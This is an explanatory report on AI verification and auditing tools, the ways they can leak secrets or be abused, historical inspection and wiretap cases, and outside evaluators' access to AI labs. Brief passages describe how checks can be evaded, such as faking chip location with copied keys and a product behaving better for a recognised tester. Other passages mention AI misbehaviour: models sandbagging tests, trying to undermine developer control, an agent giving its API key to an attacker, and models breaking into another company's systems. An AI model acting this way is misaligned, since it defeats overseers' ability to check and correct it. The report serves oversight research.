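# How AI verification tools can leak secrets or be misused, and how the risk can be limited

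## What are AI verification tools, and how could they be misused?

AI verification means checking whether a company or government that builds or runs artificial intelligence is doing what it claims. A company may claim that it tested a model for dangerous abilities before release, or that its chips are still in the country where it installed them. A government may assure a rival that it has no secret AI project. The tools for checking these claims range from audits of internal documents to chips that produce signed evidence about what they are running.

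Some of this is already happening. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Much of the rest exists only as prototypes and proposals. In either case, a tool that lets an outsider see into a data centre may reveal too much to that outsider or give someone else access.

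### Why a developer's own word is not enough

Researchers in this field borrow two terms from computer security. The prover is the party whose conduct is being checked, such as an AI developer or a data centre operator. The verifier is the party that checks, such as an auditor, a regulator or another state. One body can be both, as when a government checks the companies on its territory and then has to prove to a foreign government that they are keeping to a treaty.

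*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from a declaration in which the prover states what large-scale computing equipment it owns and what it used the equipment for. The verifier then has to establish that the declaration is accurate, that the declared work is within the rules, and that the prover left nothing out. The last check is needed because a regulator can only test models it knows about.

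Current rules mostly rely on what developers declare. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the approaches of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on computing figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to check them. For example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, as counted by the developer.

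*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why asking companies to publish more is not enough. Companies in other industries have a poor record of "checking their own homework", and many of the details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential or need an expert to interpret them. Testing the public product is not enough either. Baker and colleagues point out that such tests miss anything the company runs only in-house, and that a dishonest company might recognise the tester and make the product behave better for them. The product's answers also reveal little about how the company trained the model.

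Verification tools are useful even if developers are honest, because outsiders can't tell an honest claim from a false one. A company that really does hold back therefore gets no credit for it. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that suspicion between developers reinforces itself, because each fears that its rivals are breaking the rules and speeds up in response. This is probably the best argument for verification tools, since it gives developers a reason to want them too.

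### Four families of tool

Auditor access lets independent experts see non-public information to check whether a company's safety and security practices match its claims. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine the internals of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and interview staff. The most sensitive item at the company is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. An audit can establish more when access is deeper, and Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

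Public disclosure covers the safety reports that developers publish about their models, describing the tests, the findings and the safeguards added. Customers, journalists and courts can hold the company to these reports. Disclosure reaches more people than an audit does, but the company usually decides what to include and what to redact (remove before publication).

Usage records show who used computing power or a model, how much, and sometimes for what. Some of this is telemetry, data that a device or program sends back about its state, use or location. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already collect much of it for billing and fraud detection. Ansari lists chip-hours, chip types, network layout, power draw and bandwidth. Proposals would add identity checks on large customers, modelled on those at banks. Software can also guess from such signals what kind of work a machine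 is doing. In one set of experiments Ansari cites, classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work.

Hardware checks could use evidence from the machines themselves to establish how much computation a training run used, how many chips an operator had wired together, or where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech version, in which inspectors visit data centres, count chips and set up security cameras. A high-tech version would gather the evidence remotely. Some designs also make a chip stop working unless it holds a valid licence, so the tool can stop the prover as well as observe it.

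In these remote checks, attestation is a signed statement by a piece of hardware about its identity and the software it is running. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document from the body that develops technical standards for the internet, describes a device producing believable information about itself so that a distant party can decide whether to trust it. The signature can be trusted only if it traces back to a root of trust, the key or component on which every later check depends. The chip maker usually holds or installs this root. NIST's *roots of trust*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, describes such components as "inherently trusted". The system has nothing more basic to check them against.

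A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor designed to hide code and data even from the machine's owner. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) combines it with attestation, which lets an outsider confirm which program ran inside the isolated area.

In cryptography, a commitment is a short fingerprint of a record that hides its content but prevents the prover from changing the record later without being detected. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

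### One data centre, four kinds of harm

People who propose these tools have written about their dangers for some time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) lists threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets, economic costs and the concentration of power. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) describes some governance tools as "dual-use": hardware that lets a government observe the largest private AI projects could also let it spy on individuals who use the same hardware for legitimate purposes.

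In AI policy, "dual-use" usually describes the model, but Reuel and colleagues use it to describe the inspection equipment. In its older sense, the term refers to technology with both civil and military applications. US policy has extended it to cover dangerous capabilities more broadly. The *Glossary* from NTIA, a US government agency, defines a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its potential to pose serious security risks, such as making chemical or biological weapons easier to build. A monitoring system can be dangerous even if the model it monitors is harmless, and vice versa.

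A hypothetical data centre with 20,000 AI chips helps to separate the ways a tool can do harm. The owner uses half of the chips for its own models and rents out the rest to tenants that include a drug company and a newspaper. A regulator enforces only one rule, which bans anyone from using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model that has not passed certain safety tests. If each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the whole data centre performs about 7 × 10²³ a day and would need roughly 145 days to reach the limit.

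With this arithmetic, the regulator doesn't have to know everything. If the owner can account for 90% of the chip time, the remaining 10% is equivalent to 2,000 chips, which would take almost four years to break the rule. Scher and Thiergart call this approach "compute accounting".

The regulator uses all four families of tool. An auditor reads the training records, the owner publishes a safety report, and the cloud business hands over its usage logs. The chips attest to their location. A device of the kind proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sits on the cable that connects the building to the outside world. It fingerprints and timestamps all traffic in and out, and the owner must later show that its declared work matches the fingerprints.

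The most obvious danger is that a tool leaks the information it collects. A thief who steals an auditor's laptop could get a description of the audited company's training method. A clerk could pass usage logs to a competitor, which would learn that a drug company had just rented 3,000 chips for six weeks. Even without seeing any of the drug company's data, the competitor would know that something large was under way. The amount of information leaked matters a great deal. Baker and colleagues note that a yes-or-no verdict is a single bit, whereas the weights of a large model may run to terabytes. Even a few kilobytes could carry an algorithm or a sample of users' data.

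A tool can also do harm even if its operator is legitimate and nobody hacks it. Suppose a regulator collects logs to enforce a rule about AI training, and the police later use them to find out that a newspaper has been analysing leaked government documents. This gradual spread to new uses is usually called function creep.

O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that a monitoring body could gain extensive information about companies and the public, and perhaps control over which AI work goes ahead. They also point out that authoritarian governments already use facial recognition and internet censorship, so it is unclear how much verification tools would add to the powers governments already have. This argument is weaker for a state where no single office has held such records before than for one that already watches everyone.

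An outsider may take over the tool, even if the regulator itself never misuses it. O'Gara and colleagues argue that attackers could use a regulator's reporting channels to reach sensitive information, or its enforcement powers to disrupt legitimate work. If the chips in the hypothetical data centre run only with a licence, an attacker who steals the key that signs licences might be able to withhold them from the drug company, the newspaper and the owner. A fingerprinting device with no power over the chips can't be used to stop them running, though an attacker might still copy what it records.

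False assurance, in which a verifier wrongly concludes that everything is in order, differs from the other risks because it need not involve the loss of any secret. Scher and Thiergart give the standard hardware case: someone who extracts the private key with which a chip signs its location reports can fake its location. In their example, the owner ships 2,000 chips abroad while a computer in the original building uses copied keys to respond to location checks. Audits can also give false assurance. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems, and that auditing could become a checkbox exercise.

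Even sound inspections of individual data centres can miss a model trained across several of them. Ten such data centres, each with a tenth of its chip time unaccounted for, would together have the equivalent of 20,000 chips to spare. If they could train one model together efficiently, they would reach the limit in the same 145 days, though each had passed its own inspection. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing the use of models after training. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production, but the paper judged none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

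Reducing one of these harms can make another worse, which makes the tools harder to design. A tool that outputs one bit leaks very little, but it also gives the verifier little chance to notice that something is wrong. Baker and colleagues describe the same difficulty in deciding whether the prover may read the tests in advance. Reading them would let the prover check that they will not extract its secrets, but would also let it work out how to cheat.

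### Who is exposed

Developers fear that verification tools could leak their model weights and training methods, which competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to have. O'Gara and colleagues point out that leaked breakthroughs would help rivals move faster, and that the fear of leaks alone could push a developer to hurry. Verification is supposed to ease the race between developers, but a badly built system might intensify it.

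Cloud customers can come under observation even if the regulator has no concerns about them. The drug company and the newspaper are observed only because they rent chips in the same building as a large AI developer. Their business plans and confidential sources could be exposed, and they could lose their cloud service if someone misuses an enforcement tool.

For ordinary users, the danger is mostly in records of how they use AI. Ansari notes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring each query directly affects privacy in a way that monitoring each training run does not. Defenders of hardware checks often say that the checks would leave private computers alone, and O’Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that supports this, with high-end AI chips for data centres making up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. But people who own no such chip still send their questions to models that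 run on them, and a narrow rule about hardware does not by itself protect those conversations.

States worry about espionage and their armed forces. A serious treaty would presumably have to cover some government and military chips, where a leak could do far more harm than the leak of a trade secret. Baker and colleagues also consider whether an adversary could use a declared list of data centres to choose military targets. They think the risk is manageable, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

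## What went wrong when inspection and wiretapping powers were abused?

Governments have run wiretaps and weapons inspections for decades, so there is a record of what happens when people misuse them. People on both sides of the argument over AI verification cite this record.

### Wiretaps in the wrong hands

Most phone companies have to be able to tap a line when a court orders it. In Greece, the police bring the company a warrant, and its exchange then copies the suspect's calls to a line where officers can listen. In August 2004, shortly before the Athens Olympics, someone secretly installed software on Vodafone Greece's exchanges to use this function without a warrant. The intruders tapped about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister and his wife, several ministers, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. Prevelakis and Spinellis's *The Athens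 Affair* reconstructs the case largely from testimony to a parliamentary committee.

The taps ran for months and were discovered by accident. In January 2005 the intruders updated their software, and some text messages stopped arriving. Vodafone asked Ericsson, which made the exchanges, to find the fault, and Ericsson found the hidden program. Vodafone's Greek chief executive ordered its removal within days. The removal almost certainly warned the intruders, and investigators lost the chance to locate the phones the intruders were listening on.

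Poor record-keeping made the investigation even harder. The exchanges kept their transaction logs for only five days because the logs shared disk space with billing data. During the investigation, Vodafone upgraded two servers and wiped their access logs, and destroyed visitor books under its normal retention rules. The Greek communications privacy authority fined the company €76 million in December 2006. By mid-2007 nobody had established who was responsible. Theories included an inside job and involvement by an American intelligence agency, but Prevelakis and Spinellis endorsed neither.

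Vodafone had not bought Ericsson's wiretapping option, but a software upgrade in 2003 installed part of it. The upgrade made it possible to tap phones but did not include the separate program in which staff were supposed to enter each warrant. Without that program, auditors lacked the usual check, which compares a list of authorised taps with the taps actually running. The intruders hid their own list, so the comparison might have missed them anyway.

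The United States later had a larger case. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report from the month before that hackers affiliated with China had broken into several telecommunications companies. In this campaign, known as Salt Typhoon, the hackers stole customers' call records and gained access to the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied some information covered by court-ordered requests from law enforcement. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, named AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile among the affected networks and reported that Chinese officials denied the allegations.

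The official statement does not establish that the hackers set up their own taps, as the intruders in Greece did. Copying the requests could still be damaging, because a list of wiretap targets could tell a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the FBI has noticed. ABC News' *Investigation into Chinese hacking reveals 'broad and significant' spying effort, FBI says* raised the possibility that the hackers were after surveillance programmes of this kind. In 2025, CISA and its partners advised network operators to fix known flaws, secure the equipment at the edges of their networks and collect their logs centrally.

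Security researchers drew somewhat different lessons from the Greek case. Spinellis's *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* recounts that Matt Blaze took it as evidence that built-in wiretapping functions become attractive targets. Steven Bellovin agreed but put more weight on logging and procedure. If Blaze's point matters more, the safest course is not to build the function at all, while Bellovin's leaves more room for building it and monitoring it closely.

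Blaze had already helped defeat an earlier scheme, the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. The chip would have encrypted phone calls while letting the police decrypt them. Under an arrangement called key escrow, the government would hold a copy of each chip's key. To guard against abuse, it planned to split each copy between two agencies, which would release their halves only for lawful wiretaps. Critics pointed out that both agencies belonged to the executive branch, and that a store of keys would attract foreign spies. The encryption method was also classified, so most outsiders had to take its quality on trust.

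In 1994 Blaze showed that users could keep the Clipper chip's encryption while defeating the escrow, so the chip might not even give police the access it was designed to provide. Few people bought the devices, and the government gave up the plan within a few years. No theft of escrowed keys is known, so Clipper is better evidence of what buyers will trust than of how often stores of keys leak. Nvidia now cites it in arguing against backdoors and kill switches in AI chips.

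### Spying through the UN's cameras

According to the *Washington Post*, a government helping UN weapons inspectors in Iraq used the inspectors' equipment for its own spying. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. A UN body called UNSCOM handled everything except the nuclear part. Its remote monitoring system eventually covered more than 300 sites, many with video cameras. Inspectors at first drove out to collect the tapes, but from March 1996, with Iraq's consent, radio relays sent the pictures to Baghdad.

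*U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999) reported that the American technicians who installed those relays were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in them. The antennas picked up ordinary Iraqi military communications. UNSCOM's leaders knew about a separate eavesdropping operation aimed at Iraq's efforts to hide weapons. *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* (Springer) explains that UNSCOM did not know about the operation in the relays, and that the information it collected had nothing to do with UNSCOM's task. One inspector told Gellman that the UN had no interest in the troop rotation policy of an Iraqi army corps.

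American officials had considered the danger of discrediting arms inspections. They told Gellman they had thought the risk worth taking because the stakes in Iraq were high and discovery seemed unlikely. But an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed suspicious transmissions and reported them to Tehran. Britain intercepted the report and asked the Americans for an explanation in May 1997. The public found out in 1999, when US government employees talked to the press.

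The account relies on anonymous officials and classified documents, and not everyone accepted it. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that the White House acknowledged gathering intelligence but insisted that everything it did was to support UNSCOM. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM when the relays were installed, doubted that anyone could have hidden antennas there because the Iraqis constantly took the stations apart. His objection is reasonable, but if Gellman was right, the Iraqis handled the equipment and still missed what was inside it. Any AI scheme that relies on the prover to examine the verifier's hardware could fail in the same way.

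The spying alone does not explain why the inspections ended. Iraq had obstructed them for years, and the Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* describes Iraqi agents bugging inspectors' hotel rooms and placing spies in UNSCOM's Baghdad operation. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes and before most of the revelations about UNSCOM's use for spying. The inspections had also achieved a good deal. *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) reported that UNSCOM had destroyed or otherwise accounted for 817 of the 819 relevant missiles Iraq had imported.

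The allegations affected how the UN set up later inspections. A UN panel chaired by Amorim recommended hiring more inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments, having intelligence flow only from governments to the inspectors, and not using the monitoring system for other purposes. The Security Council largely followed these recommendations when it replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC. A chapter of Britain's Iraq Inquiry report, *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, attributes the replacement to allegations that UNSCOM had been partial and that Western agencies had used it to spy. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, drew his 270 staff from 44 countries, and the Mail & Guardian reported that only 27 of them were American.

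The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, questioned one-way intelligence. It argued that inspectors who found a suspicious machine needed to ask the country that had supplied it for more information, as UNSCOM's inspectors had routinely done. A rule against telling governments anything would make such questions difficult.

### A personality quiz on Facebook

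Cambridge Analytica is the usual example of research data being used for another purpose. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, collected Facebook data through a personality quiz presented as academic research. About 300,000 people installed it. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about users' friends too, and it later estimated that the quiz had collected data on up to 87 million people. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

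The *Guardian* reported this in December 2015. Facebook demanded that everyone involved delete the data, and accepted their assurances that they had. In March 2018 the *Observer* and the *New York Times* reported, with help from the former employee Christopher Wylie, that copies still existed. By then, Facebook had stopped apps from collecting friends' data this way. The US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 over its privacy practices. Facebook also restricted access to data, which hurt many honest researchers who depended on it.

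The comparison with AI audits is loose, since Facebook had opened this route to app developers in general and had not chosen Kogan as an inspector. But like Facebook, an AI developer that gives an evaluator a copy of its records can demand that the evaluator delete them but has no good way to check that it did.

### How chemical inspectors protect secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention instead lets the inspected party hide things from the inspectors as long as it can still show that it is obeying the treaty. The treaty's inspectorate, the OPCW, visits not only military sites but also ordinary chemical plants, whose owners have recipes and production methods to protect.

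The most detailed rules are for challenge inspections, in which one country accuses another and names a site. Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, neither country may have a national on the inspection team. The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice of the location before the team arrives at the border, and has up to 108 hours after the team's arrival to let it into the site. Until then, the accused country, and later the inspectors, record the vehicles that leave, so that evidence can't easily be driven away.

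Before the team goes in, the host explains the layout and may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. The inspectors draw up a plan, and the two sides negotiate what the team may see and do in each place, a process called managed access. The host may remove papers from offices, log off computers and cover sensitive equipment, which the treaty calls shrouding. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products. A drug company could then show that it was not making nerve gas while keeping its actual products secret.

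A host that doesn't want inspectors in every building can offer random selective access. The two sides agree on how many buildings the team may enter, and the inspectors choose which. If a site has 40 buildings, the inspectors may enter ten, and the illegal work is in one, they have a one in four chance of picking it. If the work occupies three buildings, their chance of entering at least one of them is about 59%. Letting them enter 20 buildings would raise that to 88% and still keep half the site private, though the host couldn't know in advance which half.

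A host that uses these protections to refuse full access must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in some other way, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use the rules to conceal a violation. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they think acceptable, and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

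The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* governs what happens to the information afterwards. Staff see confidential material only if they need it for their work, and their secrecy agreements last for five years after they leave. A country gets 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about it. The most sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked up at the inspected plant. If something leaks, the head of the organisation must investigate and punish any staff responsible, and in serious cases may lift their legal immunity. But the organisation itself is not liable, so a company that loses a trade secret can't recover its losses from it. A commission of independent experts hears disputes between a country and the organisation.

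The routine part of this system is used often. OPCW (2025) reported 229 inspections in 2024, 200 of them at industrial facilities. The OPCW protects confidentiality even in its public report, which refers to one of the eight countries that have declared chemical weapons only as "a State Party", at that country's request. No country requested a challenge inspection that year, so the fullest version of managed access was not tested on an openly accused host. Protecting secrets also doesn't guarantee that inspectors will catch cheating. In 2024 the OPCW was still trying to resolve shortcomings in the declaration that Syria had made after joining the treaty in 2013.

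### Why the United States refused a similar system for biology

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but contains no verification measures, according to the Arms Control Association. Countries spent six and a half years negotiating a protocol to strengthen it, and had a 218-page draft by 2001. That July, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support the draft even with changes.

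*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives the risk to trade and defence secrets as one of the main reasons the United States rejected the draft protocol. A biotechnology company's overall capacity can reveal the size of its market, and the arrangement of its equipment may be what makes it efficient. Because such innocent-looking details can reveal secrets, a company would have to cover up a great deal, which would look suspicious, and it still could not be sure that inspectors hadn't worked something out. A competitor could also make a false accusation, and the company might have to reveal its secrets to refute it.

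But Mahley also thought the inspections would not work. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable plants, whereas the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of facilities that could matter for biological weapons. Inspectors would see only a small, nearly random selection of facilities, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating. More intrusive visits would increase the risk to secrets without solving this. The United States therefore objected that the inspections would achieve too little to justify the risk, which is a stronger argument than saying that any leak is unacceptable. Other delegations had their own demands, including an end to separate export controls, so the talks might have failed anyway.

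### How much of this applies to AI

Several of the cases involved a standing power over many people's equipment. Whoever controlled the tapping function in a Greek exchange could listen to any of a large number of customers, and the Clipper plan would have given the government a copy of every chip's key. Some AI proposals would create a similar power, notably those for chips that stop working without a licence, but an auditor who reads documents at a company's office doesn't have it.

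Secrecy is an important difference between wiretapping and AI verification. A wiretap is useful only if the target doesn't know about it, so the target can't notice abuse and complain. An AI developer would normally know that a verifier was checking it, and could object to the equipment or the questions. Cloud customers and ordinary users are more like wiretap targets, because they may not know what records the data centre's owner has passed on.

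Dependence on one powerful supplier may be the hardest weakness to remove. UNSCOM relied on American technicians because it lacked its own, and a treaty on AI could end up relying on chips whose root of trust belongs to a company in one of the countries involved. A Chinese developer that had to accept signed statements from American chips, or the reverse, would have good reason to fear spying like that done through the relays in Iraq. UNMOVIC recruited inspectors from many countries, but that remedy would not address a chip maker's control of a key.

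Weak logging, by contrast, is avoidable. Vodafone could have paid for enough storage to keep its records for longer than five days. In AI verification, however, detailed logs of who used a model and for what are worth stealing. Collecting them in one place, as CISA advises for telecommunications, helps investigators but also makes it easier to steal them all at once.

Only some managed access techniques carry over to AI. Random selection suits it quite well. A developer could make cryptographic commitments to all its training records and then let an auditor choose which ones to open. Watching the exits works less well, because someone can copy or delete a file without physically taking anything off the site. Shrouding is also harder. A chemical inspector can test a sample while a cloth covers the control panel, but the files that would prove how a developer trained a model may be the same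 ones it wants to hide. A closer parallel is the information barrier from nuclear inspection, a machine that examines a secret object and displays only a pass or fail.

Mahley's objection about the number of sites is weaker for the largest AI projects, which need big data centres that are fairly easy to count. It would become stronger again if dangerous models could be trained on small collections of chips. Inspectors would then face a problem more like the one in biology, with too many places to look and secrets at risk in each.

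We can't tell from these cases how often such tools fail. Wiretapping systems that worked properly for decades attracted far less attention than the scandals, so looking only at famous cases can make failures seem too common. But these cases also leave out abuses that were never discovered, which can make failures seem too rare. The Greek taps came to light only because text messages went missing, and the eavesdropping in Iraq only because officials talked.

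## What could an outside evaluator leak or set loose?

AI developers already let outside evaluators test their models, and the deeper the evaluators' access, the more they could leak. Much of the debate about how much access they should have goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024), which compares three kinds. An evaluator with black-box access can only send the model queries and read its answers. White-box access adds the model's inner workings, including its weights. Outside-the-box access covers related material, such as code, training data, internal documents and the developer's own test results.

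When most audits of leading models were black-box, Casper and colleagues argued that such audits missed too much, and that technical, physical and legal safeguards could keep the risks of deeper access small. Some developers have since given outside evaluators much deeper access, so there is now some evidence about how well those safeguards work.

### Sending queries

An evaluator who can only send queries learns what the model will do when asked, such as whether it can help someone break into a computer. If the developer hasn't released the model yet, the evaluator also learns that it exists and roughly how good it is. To send queries, the evaluator's software needs an API key, a long password issued by the developer. If someone steals the key, they can use the model until the key is cancelled.

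METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, reported that in March 2026 one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google login (METR, 2026). A flaw in the app, which the researcher had built with AI, silently switched off the login and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, and the agent supplied it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits.

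METR was slow to notice the theft because its own tests are so large that heavy use and strange error messages seemed normal. The developer had donated the credits, so there was also no bill to reveal the theft. The key gave access only to public models, so the attacker got free computing but no secrets. Losing a key to an unreleased model, or to one without its usual safeguards, would have been much more serious.

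Fairly ordinary controls, such as spending limits and keys that expire quickly, suit this level of access. METR had no way to put a spending limit on the stolen key. It has since added spending alerts where it can and made its credentials expire sooner.

### Seeing internal signals and fine-tuning

Some evaluators also see information hidden from ordinary users, notably the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it had given several organisations direct access to this reasoning. It can help them spot sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, because it sometimes shows whether the model couldn't solve a problem or held back. A wrong answer alone doesn't show this.

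Hidden reasoning is also valuable to competitors, who could use it to train their own models. METR puts transcripts with hidden reasoning in the second most sensitive of its four data classes, along with keys to unreleased models. In May 2026 METR learned that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to leading models. They used AI agents to look for weaknesses in its public websites and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords.

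Around the same time, METR had accidentally left open a way to query one of its databases. The database should have held only non-sensitive results, but it also contained some sensitive ones. METR took the tool offline when it heard about the hackers, then put it back a few days later without noticing the bug. It learned of the bug from an independent researcher. METR found no sign that the hackers had discovered the bug or read anything private, but this was partly luck. A promise of confidentiality does not prevent such mistakes. METR responded by running its public websites on systems separate from its internal ones.

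An evaluator might fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new examples, to find out what a determined criminal could get it to do. If the experiment works, the evaluator holds a more dangerous model than the one it received.

The developer can avoid this by doing the training itself and letting outsiders check the work. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It estimated how much harm someone could do with the model in areas such as biology and hacking by fine-tuning it, and shared its methods and results with outside reviewers over several weeks. They recommended changes, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. OpenAI chose this arrangement mainly because few organisations outside the big AI companies could run such an experiment. The arrangement also meant that no outsider had to hold the dangerous version,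 although the reviewers had to rely on evidence that OpenAI had produced.

### Holding the weights

Anyone with the weights, whether an evaluator or a thief, can study how the model arrives at an answer, retrain it freely and strip out any safeguards that training put into it. A company can't recall copied weights the way it can cancel a stolen API key. Keeping the weights on the developer's machines is therefore much safer, with the evaluator either working there or sending instructions through an interface that returns only the results. Casper and colleagues discussed both options.

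Weights are at least hard to smuggle out because they are so large. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and only two gigabytes a day could leave the network unnoticed, copying them all would take 1,000 days. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default, and that fewer people and programs have standing access to the systems that contain weights. Both measures protect against dishonest employees as much as dishonest evaluators.

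### Reading documents and talking to staff

Documents don't have that protection, because a visitor could simply memorise the page that matters.

Evaluators want to see documents because tests of a finished model don't show what happens inside the company before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests also reveal little about whether the company monitors every use of the model or how staff respond to anything worrying.

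An outside evaluator can hold a very large amount of material. METR investigated after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026. It worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. METR's most sensitive class of data covers the design of models, training processes, release dates and internal incidents.

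Evaluators can't unlearn what they've seen, so the controls at this level are mostly rules about people. A non-disclosure agreement lets a company take action after a leak, and a cool-off period can delay an evaluator's move to a rival developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate. This rule is usually meant to prevent bias, but it also limits insider trading. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that Anthropic was planning to go public at a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Anyone who knew about an unannounced safety incident at such a company could make a lot of money by trading on it, without passing any documents to a competitor.

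### The terms evaluators work under now

For years, outside evaluators had much less power than the word "auditor" implies. METR published *Clarifying METR's auditing role* to correct the impression that it was an auditor, explaining that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything.

Contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025 required evaluators to sign non-disclosure agreements and get OpenAI's approval before publishing. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models and the evaluator's own work if it drew on them. An evaluator that discovered a danger in an unreleased model therefore needed OpenAI's permission to tell the public. OpenAI offered to pay evaluators, though some declined, and said payment never depended on the results.

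METR's access grew in early 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR still needed the companies' approval before publishing any non-public information.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies. His rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea. The following month, Anthropic announced that it had begun doing this with a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given the six-member team company equipment and workspace. IT之家 reported that the team could use roughly the same internal tools and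 systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on risk.

Anthropic doesn't pay METR for this work, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them, but Anthropic can require METR to remove information in specified categories. These removals can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic cut it.

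Company equipment is probably the most useful protection here. If METR's evaluators do all their reading on laptops supplied by Anthropic, Anthropic's secrets don't have to pass through METR's servers, and a break-in at METR would expose less. But this makes the evaluators somewhat less independent, because a company that supplies the laptop can in principle see which files an evaluator opens.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. Unlike those examiners, who work for a public authority, METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Critics quoted by IT之家 pointed to possible conflicts of interest and called for stronger government regulation.

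OpenAI followed in November with four groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work is narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

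The assessors work in a secure environment at OpenAI's offices, under rules about conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research also negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". These explanations reveal almost none of OpenAI's secrets, and they help guard against false assurance because readers can find out what the evaluators didn't get to see.

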